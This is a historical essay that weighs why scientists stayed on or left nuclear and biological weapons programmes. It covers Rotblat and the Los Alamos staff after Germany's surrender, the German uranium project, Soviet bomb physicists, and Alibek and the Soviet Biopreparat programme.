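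The documentary *Day After Trinity* makes the scientists' behaviour look stranger than it probably was. Its narrator says that American intelligence learned in late 1944 that the German effort had failed, and that Los Alamos "nevertheless" went over to a six-day week shortly afterwards. That would be damning if the people working the extra day had read the intelligence reports, but hardly any of them had.

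May 1945 is a much better test of whether fear of a rival kept the scientists at work. After Germany surrendered, nobody at the laboratory could think a German bomb was coming, and the Trinity test was still ten weeks away. Japan was not a rival in building a bomb either, since, according to CERN Courier, it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make one. Bush had already told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany.

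### Rotblat leaves

The most famous response to the fading threat, Rotblat's, came before the German surrender. He was then living with Chadwick's family, and Groves often dined there when he visited the laboratory. In the memoir excerpted as *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalled Groves remarking one evening in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was, of course, to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day to tie down the German army, and he felt that an ally was being betrayed.

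Rotblat did not claim to remember Groves's exact words, and the versions of the remark differ. Rotblat's memoir has "real purpose", the interview with Sherwin has "one purpose", and a third version, quoted by OSTI, has "the whole purpose". The wording matters because if Groves thought the Soviets were one purpose of the bomb, he might still have been worried about Germany, but if they were the whole purpose, he saw the race with Germany as a pretext by early 1944. Wellerstein finds it plausible enough that Groves said something of the kind, since the Soviet Union was the obvious adversary after the war, but he also thinks the story has an element of being "too perfect".

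The remark did not make Rotblat leave. Norris compared the story with Groves's appointment book and concluded that the dinner most likely took place in the last week of March, so Rotblat worked on the bomb for another eight months after hearing the remark. A contributor to The New York Review of Books, who had exchanged e-mails with Rotblat late in his life, reported in 2005 that the remark had shocked him but that he left for another reason.

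During those months, Niels Bohr used to come to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to listen to the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race he expected between East and West. Rotblat was increasingly unhappy. He is the one scientist known for leaving when the German threat went away, but he stayed for most of 1944 even though he already thought the threat improbable. He told the National Security Archive, in its *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, that he carried on because he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. Groves had used the same reasoning with Dill.

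Then Chadwick told Rotblat that, according to intelligence, the Germans were not working on a bomb, and a few days later Rotblat said he wanted to leave. In 1989 he was certain that the conversation with Chadwick took place in October 1944. This surprised Sherwin because Alsos had not yet reported its findings, which OSTI's account dates to November. But the British had reached much the same view a year earlier, so October is possible.

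Chadwick warned Rotblat that leaving would cause trouble with the Americans, and sent him to the security officer, Captain Peer de Silva, who had a thick dossier on him. According to the dossier, Rotblat planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. This was nonsense. The agents had supplied dates and places for conversations they had made up, and Rotblat could show that he had been elsewhere. But he had broken a rule by visiting a young woman in Santa Fe. He said she was in some distress and he was trying to help her. Chadwick had given permission for the visits, but security regulations forbade them.

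De Silva conceded that the dossier was worthless, but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The officials threatened to arrest him if he did, according to *The New York Review of Books*. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, Tola, whom he had left in Poland in 1939. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box with all his research notes and letters vanished on the train between Washington and New York. In March 1945 he learned that the Nazis had murdered Tola in the Belzec extermination camp, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*.

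The ban on Rotblat explaining his departure seems to have worked. He did his experiments with the cyclotron, a particle accelerator that Wilson's group ran, yet Wilson said in the film that he knew of nobody who had left or suggested leaving, although there might have been someone he hadn't heard about. A physicist who wondered in May 1945 whether to leave would have thought that nobody had done it, because the security officers had hidden the only example that might have encouraged him.

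### A story with something left out

If Rotblat's account is right, he is a nearly perfect positive result for the test, because he joined over the German threat and asked to leave within days of hearing that it had gone. But he first published the account forty years later, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1985. He had not wanted to talk about it, and wrote it only after an editor pressed him. By then he had spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons, and most of the magazine's readers would have admired what he did.

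Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, has found other possible reasons for his departure. Wellerstein, who heard Brown speak in 2012, reports that Rotblat wrote that he had left the personal elements out of his story, but that this did not mean they were unimportant. His wife and family were in occupied Poland. He had refused to give up his Polish citizenship because he meant to go home after the war. Groves did not want people carrying knowledge of the bomb all over the world, and had let Rotblat into the project only as an exception.

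Brown goes further and argues that the British pushed Rotblat out. In December 1944 the British and Americans were quarrelling over French scientists who had worked on the project in Canada and wanted to return to Paris. Their old chief there, Joliot, was a Communist. Removing everyone who was not British from his mission would have simplified matters for Chadwick, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen.

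This could be true without making Rotblat's story false. If he asked to leave in October or November, the French quarrel came too late to give him the idea, though it may have made Chadwick more willing to release him. The main evidence for that date is Rotblat's own memory. His memory of Chadwick is also hard to reconcile with Brown's argument, since he described a man who was unhappy about the request, not one who had been looking for a way to be rid of him.

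Rotblat's family in Poland is the more serious complication. He admitted that the cover story about his wife was partly true. If worry about her would have taken him back to Europe that winter anyway, the news about Germany was enough to make him leave but not necessary. Nobody can now know whether it would have. He had, however, agonised over the bomb since 1939, long before Chadwick gave him the news, and after the war he moved into medical physics. But Brown points out that for some years he went on teaching nuclear physics to people who he knew would work on the British atomic programme.

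### Was he the only one?

Writers often call Rotblat the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. The most careful version, in Holdren's obituary *Retrospective* (2005), is that he was the only one to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would not succeed. The qualification is needed because people left the project for many other reasons. Condon, for instance, had left Los Alamos in 1943 over the security rules.

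Even Holdren's version goes slightly beyond the evidence. Rotblat's colleagues believed for years that he had left because of his family. Security officers concealed his real reason until he published it in 1985, and they could also have concealed the reason of someone who died without writing a memoir. The contributor to *The New York Review of Books* put it better by writing "as far as I know". Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for this reason. Two or three others may have done the same, but fifty could hardly have done so unnoticed.

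### What his colleagues told him

Rotblat wanted to know why the others stayed, since for many of them too the German threat had been the main motive. He sorted the answers roughly as follows:

- Most often, people said they were curious. They had a strong urge to find out whether the calculations would come true, and thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test.
- Others thought the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. They would wait until peace came, and then try to make sure that nobody used it again.
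- Still others agreed that the project should have stopped, but would not take a stand alone because they feared for their careers.

Rotblat went on to say that all three groups together, the scientists with a social conscience, were a minority. People who quote this list in support of the fascination view tend to leave that out. Most scientists, he said, "were not bothered by moral scruples" and were content to let others decide how their work was used. He therefore ranked curiosity first only for the minority. He doesn't say what kept the majority at work, which could have been fascination, patriotism, ambition or habit.

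The list has other weaknesses as evidence, including its lack of numbers. Once Rotblat had announced that he was leaving, he could not discuss the question with anyone, so he relied on earlier conversations and on others "much later", when the bomb had worked and people knew what it had done. Anyone who talked to him after the war was also explaining himself to someone who had left the project. A majority that never raised the subject with Rotblat may also have had more scruples than he supposed. The weapons designers Gusterson studied at Livermore each wrongly believed that their colleagues never thought about such things.

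In the later interview with the National Security Archive, Rotblat gave more weight to Japan. He said many people came to feel that the bomb might have to be used as they heard how cruelly Japan treated its prisoners. He thought this was true even of Oppenheimer, who would otherwise have felt as Rotblat did. He was also more specific about the first group, saying that, having gone so far, they wanted to stay until the test, "and then perhaps they would leave the project". This is close to a prediction, and it can be roughly checked against the events of July and August 1945.

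### The impact of the gadget

At least one group discussed the question openly. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in April 1982, Wilson said he had been a pacifist before the war. His group from Princeton had a reputation for being slightly radical, largely because it complained about things like the lack of sidewalks. Early in 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", gadget being the laboratory's word for the bomb. The title made fun of the solemn lectures at Princeton about the impact of one thing on another.

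Oppenheimer warned Wilson that he would get into trouble with the security people and suggested not holding the meeting. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer, who came. Perhaps twenty people, including Weisskopf, gathered in the very cold cyclotron building to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

Oppenheimer, whose authority over his colleagues was by now enormous, dominated the discussion. He pointed out that delegates would soon meet in San Francisco to organise the United Nations. From there the argument ran like this:

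1. If the Americans could build the bomb, then anybody could.
2. A peace organised in ignorance of the bomb would therefore be a bad one.
3. The military would probably try to keep the bomb secret after the war unless somebody demonstrated it in a dramatic way.
4. The laboratory should therefore build it and demonstrate it before the new organisation took shape.

Wilson's listeners found the third step easy to believe because they had been arguing with security officers for two years. They left generally agreeing that they should go on with the work. In the film, Wilson says they decided to go back to the laboratory and work as hard as they could.

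So when the German threat faded, a reason that had nothing to do with Germany took its place. Szilard had used a similar argument in January 1944, so Oppenheimer didn't invent it to rescue the meeting. But the argument had a deadline. The San Francisco conference opened on 25 April, and the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, almost three weeks before anyone had exploded a bomb. The organisation did not formally exist until October, so someone determined to keep making the argument could have done so. There is no sign that anybody at Los Alamos reopened the question when the delegates signed. If the argument had kept the scientists at work, some of them ought at least to have noticed that its deadline was passing.

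Wilson himself came to doubt it. He began his account of the conclusion with "We came to the rationalization", then broke off to explain what they had discussed. That one word, spoken in conversation, is weak evidence that the argument was a later justification, because people sometimes say "rationalization" when they mean "rationale". In the earlier film, he said they had reached the decision "on a logical basis". He may have thought the logic was sound and still suspected that they accepted it so readily because they wanted to carry on.

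The meeting was also small. Wilson put the attendance at about twenty in the interview and at between thirty and fifty in the film, which is roughly 1 to 2.5 per cent of the some 2,200 people working at the laboratory that spring. He wasn't sure of the date either, saying only that it was cold and probably between January and April. Those who came were already uneasy enough to defy a hint from the director, but as far as anyone knows, they all stayed at the laboratory.

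### Not thinking about it

Wilson regretted staying. In the film *The Day after Trinity*, he said he would like to think he would have walked away when Germany was defeated, and that, given everything he believed before, during and after the war, he could not understand why he had not. Leaving "simply was not in the air", he said, and it was as though somebody had programmed them to do one thing and they were doing it like automatons. He felt physically sick when he heard the news of Hiroshima. After the war, he said, he gave up his security clearance and never worked on bombs again.

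Frank Oppenheimer, the director's brother and also a physicist, remembered the weeks after the German surrender in much the same way. He said the fervour for the bomb had been mostly anti-fascist, but "nobody slowed up one little bit". They kept working, he said, not because of Japan but because the machinery had caught them in its trap and they were anxious to get the thing to go.

Feynman gave the clearest account of this kind in *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, the text of a 1981 BBC interview. He said he joined the bomb project because he knew of no reason the Germans couldn't do what the Americans could. When Germany was defeated, it never occurred to him to reconsider why he was still working. "I simply didn't think, okay?" he said, and he called this immoral.

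Feynman's confession describes momentum more than technical fascination, though it is often cited as evidence for the latter. When the invitation came, he was writing his doctoral thesis, which he called his life's desire, and his first reaction was that he did not want to interrupt it for "this odd job". Joining meant giving up the physics that fascinated him. He said he failed to reconsider the work when the German threat faded because everyone was working very hard together, and once you have decided to do a project like that, you go on trying to make it succeed. Such momentum could keep someone at work even on a problem he didn't find elegant.

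Never asking whether to leave also differs from deciding to stay. A scientist who never asked had not weighed the war with Japan against his conscience and chosen to continue. The threat of a rival could have been his real reason for joining and have played no part in keeping him there by 1945, without an equally strong motive replacing it.

Weisskopf's case suggests some caution about trusting people's memories of what they didn't think about. Word and Silence quotes Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's biography of Oppenheimer, in which Weisskopf recalled that "the thought of quitting did not even cross my mind". Yet Wilson remembered him attending the meeting about whether they should continue. Both memories may be right, since someone can debate whether his laboratory should continue without considering leaving it himself. Or Weisskopf may have forgotten how much he worried.

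These confessions also date from about the same time. Feynman spoke in 1981 and Wilson in 1982, the film was finished by then, and Rotblat's memoir followed in 1985. In those years the public was alarmed about nuclear war, and large campaigns sought to freeze the arsenals. Mills's warning about audiences applies to all these confessions. In 1945 it would have been quite acceptable for a physicist to say that he had thought it over and wanted the bomb.

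Not everyone accepted the charge of thoughtlessness. Françoise Ulam, Stanislaw's wife, said in the film that she had wanted the bomb to succeed because it would help end the war. One young physicist insisted that the troops waiting to land in Japan were happy to have the bomb. Frank Oppenheimer said that Japan had nothing to do with it, but he was speaking about himself and his friends, and there is no way to tell how many people that included.

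### Why staying proves so little

Almost everyone stayed after the German surrender. This is only weak evidence against the view that fear of a rival was the motive, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Imagine two groups of a hundred scientists each. The first group works on the bomb out of fascination. After Germany's defeat, 95 of them would stay, and the other five would leave because they were tired, ill or homesick. The second group joined purely out of fear of a German bomb. Suppose that 85 of them would also stay, even though their reason for joining is gone, because the war is still on, their brothers are in the Pacific, their neighbours would think them deserters, and the device is nearly finished.

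| Invented figures | Stay | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fascinated scientists | 95 | 5 |
| 100 frightened scientists | 85 | 15 |
| Share of the column who are fascinated | 53% | 25% |

A scientist picked at random from the two hundred is as likely to be fascinated as frightened. If he stays, the chance that he is one of the fascinated rises only from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent (95 out of 180), so we learn almost nothing about his motive. If he leaves, the chance that he was one of the frightened rises from 50 per cent to 75 per cent (15 out of 20). Departures are informative and rare, which is why the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat gets so much attention.

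The result depends almost entirely on Japan still being at war after Germany surrendered. If Japan had surrendered on the same day, and only 20 of the frightened scientists had stayed, then 95 of the 115 scientists who stayed, or 83 per cent, would have been fascinated by the work. The test would then have distinguished well between the fascinated and the frightened.

Counting more scientists may add little to the evidence from one, because they did not decide independently. They read the same news from the Pacific, worked to the same test date and, in Wilson's building, listened to the same speech by Oppenheimer. If one shared reason kept all the frightened ones at work, then twenty people staying is hardly stronger evidence for fascination than one person staying. If twenty people had decided independently and all stayed, each would have multiplied the odds in favour of fascination by 95/85,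 and together they would have raised the odds from even to about nine to one.

Nobody knows the real rates. But only one of many hundreds of scientists is known to have left, so either well over 85% of the frightened scientists must have stayed, or there were hardly any of them left. The test can't show which. It does rule out the simplest version of the rival-threat view, that scientists who came because of Hitler would go home when he was beaten. By May 1945, fear of a German bomb was not necessary to keep them at work.

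### The exodus after Japan surrendered

Three months later they did go home. *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory, describes a "mass exodus" that began before the end of summer 1945. By October the staff had fallen from a wartime peak of 3,000 to nearly 1,000. A good part of this fall is weak evidence about motive, because so many of the staff were soldiers. Truslow and Smith, in *Manhattan District History* (1961), an official account written in 1946 and 1947, mention about 1,600 enlisted men whom the laboratory had to replace as the Army discharged them. Most of these men wanted only to get out of uniform.

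The leaders of the technical divisions were senior men, and most could have stayed at Los Alamos. Truslow and Smith list eight of them at the end of the war, including Bethe, Fermi, Bacher and Wilson. None had left in the fourteen weeks between the German and Japanese surrenders, but all eight had gone by 8 February 1946, less than six months after the fighting stopped.

The fascination view predicts these departures, since the device had worked and the interesting part was over. Technical work nearly stopped, and Truslow and Smith write of a complete psychological deflation. But people who had stayed to help win the war would also be expected to leave once it was won. They also had career reasons to leave. The academic year was starting, universities wanted to rebuild their departments, physicists were more in demand than ever, and some of the salaries were hard to refuse. Because the challenge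 of building the bomb, the war and the shortage of university posts all ended at about the same time, we can't tell from the departures which mattered most.

Rotblat had said that his curious colleagues wanted to see the Trinity test and would then perhaps leave. They saw it on 16 July, four weeks before Japan surrendered. Both histories place the exodus after the end of the war, and neither reports a wave of resignations in the second half of July. This favours the war with Japan over curiosity as the explanation for why they stayed, but only slightly, because four weeks is a short time to resign and move a family, and the work had not stopped. One physicist was preparing equipment to go with a third bomb when Japan surrendered.

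Conscience played some part in the departures. *Los Alamos* mentions people who suffered "intense pangs of conscience" and thought the government should abandon the laboratory, and one of the most senior members wanted to turn it into a monument. But the place was also unpleasant to live in, and the war no longer gave people a reason to put up with it. In the winter of 1945–46 the water pipes froze, tank trucks hauled water up from the Rio Grande, and more families left.

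Many staff could not decide whether to leave or stay. In May 1946 Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director, announced that from September the laboratory would no longer pay the fare home for staff who resigned. The undecided then quickly made up their minds, some to leave and some to stay. Truslow and Smith describe those who remained as having committed themselves to the laboratory's success by staying, although a few may have stayed only because they missed the deadline.

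Most of the senior people who left had not turned against the bomb. According to Truslow and Smith, some, like Wilson, left with strong convictions about taking any future part in secret work or weapons research. A larger number thought, three years before the first Soviet test, that the work had to continue, and were willing to varying degrees to return as consultants.

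## Weapons programmes where the rival threat was weak, mistaken or gone

At Los Alamos the German threat, the unsolved technical problem and the war with Japan all ended within about a hundred days, so it is hard to tell which motive kept the scientists at work. The motives are easier to separate in other programmes. German physicists had the same technical problem and a wartime enemy, but they thought nobody was ahead of them. Soviet biologists spent nearly twenty years competing with an American programme that had already closed. By 1992 weapons scientists in the former Soviet Union had no clear enemy, and many were barely paid.

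### Germany: a sum that nobody did

The German army took over fission research just before the war and ran it until early 1942. In *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, Popp and de Klerk (2023) estimate that this "Uranium Club" had fewer than a hundred workers, nearly all already on the staff of universities and research institutes, and cost about 10 million marks in total. The V-2 rocket cost about 2 billion, so Germany could evidently fund an enormous weapons project when its leaders wanted one.

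The German physicists apparently had little fear that the Allies would build a bomb first. In 1945 the British held ten of them at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. Popp and de Klerk conclude from the transcripts that the Germans firmly believed they were far ahead of the rest of the world until they heard about Hiroshima. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) suggests that they may have suspected former colleagues abroad were working on something secret, but that is much weaker than expecting to lose a race. In 1942 Compton had feared a German bomb because he assumed the Germans were doing what he was doing. Heisenberg and the German army thought a bomb would take longer to build than the war would last, so they had little reason to worry about an Allied one.

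Popp and colleagues remark that the extreme conditions of matter and energy in a nuclear explosion ought to have fascinated physicists. Yet nobody in the Uranium Club tried to work out how such an explosion would happen. Heisenberg, the club's intellectual leader, gave the explosive half a page in a 42-page report on reactors. At Farm Hall he tried to calculate a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction, and got it so badly wrong that Popp and de Klerk think he had never attempted it before.

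Frisch and Peierls, who had many of the same teachers, had made that calculation in Birmingham in a few days. Fear seems a better explanation of why they did it and nobody in Germany did. Their memorandum argues from the danger of a German bomb, which is hard to reconcile with Popp and colleagues' view that they were driven by pure scientific curiosity. The calculation needed only pencil and paper, with no budget or permission, so if curiosity had been enough, somebody in Germany ought to have done it.

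Perhaps the Germans never saw how technically interesting the problem was. Heisenberg pictured a bomb as a reactor running out of control and thought it would need almost pure uranium-235, which physicists could then separate only in micrograms. The German reports lack the idea of fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, which made the British calculation work. Without it, a bomb seemed conceivable but hopeless, much as the Super did in 1950. Heisenberg later called his conclusion "great luck". He had other problems he liked better, and in the middle of the war he published a book on cosmic rays and three long papers on elementary particles.

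The Germans were as competitive as anyone when a problem looked promising. Writing about his book on Zeringue's blog (2024), Walker describes how younger and less prestigious scientists challenged the established ones with a reactor built from lattices of uranium cubes. Heisenberg preferred stacks of plates, partly because the calculations were easier.

Membership of the club could also keep a man out of the army. Its scientists were officially classed as "indispensable", and Popp and de Klerk add that they had great freedom and better working conditions than in the previous twenty years. A physicist who might otherwise have gone to the Russian front had a reason to stay even if the work did not fascinate him. The protection was patchy, though, and in 1941 the army drafted ten of the younger staff of the Berlin physics institute, including almost all the doctoral students who worked directly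 on uranium.

Exemption gave the scientists a reason to keep the project going but not to promise too much. Abraham Esau, who coordinated the research before the army took over and again from late 1942, warned them against talking about a bomb. He said they might spend two years behind barbed wire trying to make one, and would be lost if they failed. Few other motives explain both why the physicists stayed on the project and why they didn't push it.

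### Reluctance, error or lack of means

Historians still disagree about why the Germans did not press for a bomb. Walker explains it mainly by Germany's priorities. While Germany was winning, it had little use for a wonder weapon, and when the war turned in the winter of 1941–42, the army wanted things that would work within months. Reed (2025), reviewing Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, adds poor coordination, Allied attacks and feuds between research groups. In a passage that Popp and colleagues quote, Walker concludes that whether the physicists tried to build a bomb "depends on the meaning of 'try'". The state never made the industrial effort, but the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had.

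Popp and de Klerk dispute that last point. They list opportunities that the physicists could have taken and didn't:

- In spring 1940 Paul Harteck, a chemist at Hamburg, borrowed 15 tonnes of dry ice for a cheap test of a chain reaction. He needed something like 12 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide, and the others sent him 185 kilograms.
- The project rejected graphite for its reactors on weak grounds and chose heavy water from occupied Norway, which cost it about two years.
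- Germany shipped some 370 tonnes of uranium oxide from Belgium during the war, and the researchers used none of it.
- From the summer of 1940 the physicists knew that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, which promised an easier route to a bomb. They needed a cyclotron to study it. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, offered to build cyclotrons as large as the American ones, and Heisenberg declined because, he said, Germany lacked the experience.

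All of these choices slowed the work, and Popp and de Klerk argue that this can't be an accident. They think both Heisenberg and the army office avoided any success that might have led Hitler to order a bomb. Heisenberg said something similar after the war. In 1968 he added that he did not want to idealise it, because "we did it also for our personal safety".

The argument from uniformity is weak, because a project that produced no bomb will show many causes of delay whether its scientists were reluctant or incompetent. There was real incompetence. Heisenberg believed that a reactor would settle at a safe temperature by itself, and his experiments had no control rods. Popp and de Klerk say this mistake would have endangered lives if a reactor had ever started up. Even if Heisenberg was secretly holding the project back, he had no reason to fool himself about reactor safety. Popp and de Klerk's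 theory also requires the army office to have shared the aim of holding the project back, which they concede they cannot prove because none of the office's internal papers survive.

Most of the testimony that the German scientists were reluctant dates from after the war. Speer's offer, for example, is known from his memoirs. Reed writes that at Farm Hall the scientists began concocting a story that they had chosen on principle to work on reactors instead of bombs, while Popp and de Klerk say that none of them ever claimed to have refused for ethical reasons. Heisenberg's remark about safety is easier to believe than either version because it does him little credit.

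Three years later Popp and de Klerk, now writing with Reed, were more cautious about motive. They ask whether the physicists held back to distance themselves from a brutal regime, and answer, "We will never know." They still insist that Germany had no failed bomb programme, because nobody started one. They think a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means, but that a few plutonium bombs were just possible if a large effort had begun by about mid-1940.

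The dispute matters less for the question of motive than it might seem, because on either account the physics itself probably did not drive the scientists towards a bomb. If Walker is right, they went as far as the state would pay for, and if Popp and de Klerk are right, they were curious but held back out of prudence.

### The Soviet bombs: every motive at once

The Soviet nuclear scientists had a rival that really was ahead. After Hiroshima, Stalin put their project under Lavrenti Beria, his chief of secret police. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway describes physicists who knew what Beria could do to them, but who mostly believed that their country needed a bomb to end the American monopoly. Stalin also paid well. In January 1946 he told Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, that the state could surely let several thousand people live very well, with their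 own cars and country houses.

In August 1949 the Soviet physicists exploded a copy of the American plutonium bomb, which spies had described to them. They had a more interesting design of their own, lighter and more powerful, which they tested in 1951, but they knew that the American one worked. Anyone who put elegance first would have chosen the Soviet design, although we can't tell from the choice whether the physicists were more afraid of America or of Beria.

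Lev Landau's conduct separates fear of the United States from fear of the Soviet police. Landau, one of the best Soviet theorists, had spent a year in Stalin's prisons before the war, and after it he did calculations for the bombs. When Stalin died in 1953, according to his colleague Isaak Khalatnikov, Landau said that he was no longer afraid and would give up the work. The United States was as strong as before and the physics was just as interesting, so fear of the police had kept him at work. Pyotr Kapitsa had got out earlier and was punished for it. He complained to Stalin about Beria in 1945 and asked to leave the project, and the following year he lost the institute he had founded.

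Andrei Sakharov, who did much to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, left the best account of how technical fascination and fear of a rival combined. In his *Memoirs* (1990) he recalled turning down weapons work twice, in 1946 and 1947, because he preferred fundamental theory. In 1948 his superiors assigned him to a hydrogen bomb group without asking him. He wrote that he had no real choice about joining, but that the energy he brought to the work was his own. He called the physics of these explosions a paradise for a theorist, but said his main reason was his conviction that the work was essential, because the country had to be strong enough to prevent another war.

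Sakharov wrote much of his memoirs after the state had taken away his honours and exiled him to a closed city. He said in them that he had believed in the weapons work, although readers would have forgiven him for saying that the authorities had forced him or that the physics had carried him away.

He also thought that American restraint in 1949 would have achieved nothing, because Stalin and Beria would have seen it as a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, the Soviets were almost certain from the start to build a hydrogen bomb anyway, and the hopes of Oppenheimer's committee were mistaken even before anyone had a good design.

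Less famous Soviet scientists described similar feelings. Gerber and Ball (2008), in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, report that many of the scientists Gerber had interviewed earlier felt bound to serve the national interest through their work. They mentioned patriotism, which for some included the military competition with the United States, and their debt to the state for their education. These scientists came from many fields and were mostly looking back, so their answers show which reasons Soviet scientists thought respectable as well as which ones motivated them.

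### Soviet germ weapons and a rival that had stopped

The Soviet biological programme is the clearest case of a mistaken threat. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, and *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the destruction of the American stocks to 1971–72. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and the next year founded Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency that secretly developed them. Ken Alibek, an army doctor who was Biopreparat's second-in-command by the late 1980s, estimates in *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) that more than sixty thousand people were working on the weapons by then.

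Yury Ovchinnikov, a young member of the Academy of Sciences who wanted money for biology, helped revive the programme. Soviet politics had crippled genetics for decades. He persuaded doubtful generals and then Leonid Brezhnev that the country must not lag behind the West in the new techniques of gene splicing. Harteck had done much the same in Germany in April 1939, when he wrote to the army about a powerful new explosive. He later explained that "there was no support for scientific research in those days". Both men may have believed their own warnings. But when scientists use a threat to pay for research they already want to do, their warnings are poor evidence of what they fear.

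In 1975, when Alibek was twenty-five, a courteous colonel in civilian clothes recruited him, speaking vaguely of biological defence. Alibek assumed the colonel was not telling the whole truth, but was too flattered to care. At his first posting, a KGB officer told him that a treaty forbade biological weapons, that the Americans had signed it too, and that "we believe that the Americans are lying". Alibek said he believed it as well. The conversation lasted five minutes, and he recalls it as the only time in his career when an official raised a question of ethics.

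Someone who had heard since childhood that the capitalist countries wanted to destroy his own could easily believe that the Americans were cheating. American deception also contributed to this belief. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a notice of a long history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes an American campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret germ-weapons programme. The two historians call the campaign a horrendous mistake. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they think it may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

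Once inside, Alibek had other reasons to stay. He found it magical to grow cultures from particles he could barely see under a microscope, and in his first months he was too excited to sleep. Later he earned as much as a government minister and had a car, a driver and a flat in Moscow. Through the work he lost his sense of smell and developed allergies that kept him from eating butter, eggs and chocolate. In 1988 he helped to work out how much anthrax it would take to arm intercontinental missiles aimed at Western cities. He was thinking about whether the weapon would work, and doesn't remember giving any thought to what they were planning.

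In December 1991 Alibek went to America to see for himself whether it had a biological weapons programme. He was part of a Soviet delegation of thirteen that toured four sites. Military intelligence had prepared them with satellite photographs, and Alibek's superior, Yury Kalinin, had told one of the party to come back with evidence of weapons. At Fort Detrick in Maryland they demanded to see a suspicious round building, which held salt for icy roads. A colonel tasted it to confirm. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas another officer climbed a water tower to check that it really was a water tower. In a disused plant Alibek noticed a notebook with entries dated 1973. He counted two American anthrax specialists, compared with two thousand on the Soviet side, and concluded that there was no American programme.

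The delegation reached Moscow on the day Mikhail Gorbachev resigned as Soviet president. Kalinin attached a summary to the delegation's report claiming that the visit had proved the opposite of what Alibek had seen. Alibek resigned from Biopreparat and later in 1992 fled to the United States with his family.

### One defector's word

Alibek left within weeks of finding out that the rival programme didn't exist, but his memoir shows that his belief in it was already fading before he visited America. His case is therefore a less clean test of what happens when a threat is removed. Before the trip, he had lobbied to close the weapons programme. During the attempted coup of August 1991 he had given Kalinin a letter resigning from the army, and soon afterwards he had his staff burn their formulas for making weapons. He also says that he had been dismissive of American efforts until the briefing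 before the trip revived his doubts.

Alibek had other reasons to leave. The Soviet Union had dissolved, which made him, a Kazakh officer, a foreigner in Moscow. On the last day of the tour, an American official told the visitors that a government scientist could earn at least $50,000 a year, at a time when a leading Russian scientist made about $100 a month. Alibek asked whether he could find a job there, and everyone laughed. He had more than one sufficient reason to leave, as Rotblat may have had.

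Others who saw the same evidence responded differently. At a test site in Utah, Lev Sandakchiev, who ran the Siberian virus laboratory Vector, told his colleagues that the Americans were "doing nothing here". He went on running Vector for more than a decade, although it turned increasingly to civilian research.

*Selling the threat of bioterrorism* (Los Angeles Times, 2007) reports that American officials still valued Alibek's description of the Soviet programme, which he had helped to run, but trusted him less on things he had only heard about. Philip Russell, a retired general who had worked on smallpox for the Bush administration, came to find some of his recollections "more fanciful than precise". Alibek also wrongly said that Iraq certainly had weapons of mass destruction. He had a financial interest in raising alarm. By his own count, he had won about $28 million in federal grants and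 contracts for himself or organisations that hired him, much of it for defence against the germs he warned about.

Alibek is the only witness to his own motives, and he wrote for American readers, who would naturally prefer a man who had been deceived. The story of the KGB officer's lie suits that preference. A recruit who took it for granted that officials misled him might have doubted this statement too, but believing it was convenient. On the other hand, Alibek admits to the flattery and the privileges, though he didn't need to. The notice of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book also mentions an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their programme. Their research relied heavily on interviews with former Soviet scientists and others, evidence that supports Alibek's account but shares some of its weaknesses.

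None of this shows what the other sixty thousand thought. Alibek came to think that the most senior officials must have known the truth and kept up the fiction to give the scientists a sense of urgency. That is only his inference, and Wellerstein, in *Mysteries of the Soviet biological weapons program* (2012), still treated the reasons for the programme as an open question. But the Soviet laboratory scientists were badly placed to check, because they were told about the rival by the organisation that employed them. The refugees of 1939, by contrast, had known the German physicists and the Nazis at first hand.

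### Scientists for hire

After 1991 Biopreparat could no longer pay its scientists. In March 1992 Igor Domaradskij, a former director of one of its main institutes, was so desperate for work that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. He apparently got no answer.

The American weapons laboratories had lost the same enemy, but they used larger budgets to keep their staff. In Russia, state funding for science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, and Gerber and Ball write that by 1999 the country had about half as many researchers as in Soviet times. The comparison is crude because the Russian figures cover all of science and the whole economy was collapsing. It still suggests that funding affected how many people stayed more than having a rival did.

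Western governments worried that the scientists would sell their knowledge, so they funded grants to keep them in civilian work. To find out whether the grants helped, Deborah Ball of the Livermore laboratory and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty institutes between November 2002 and January 2003. One question was whether the scientists would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq.

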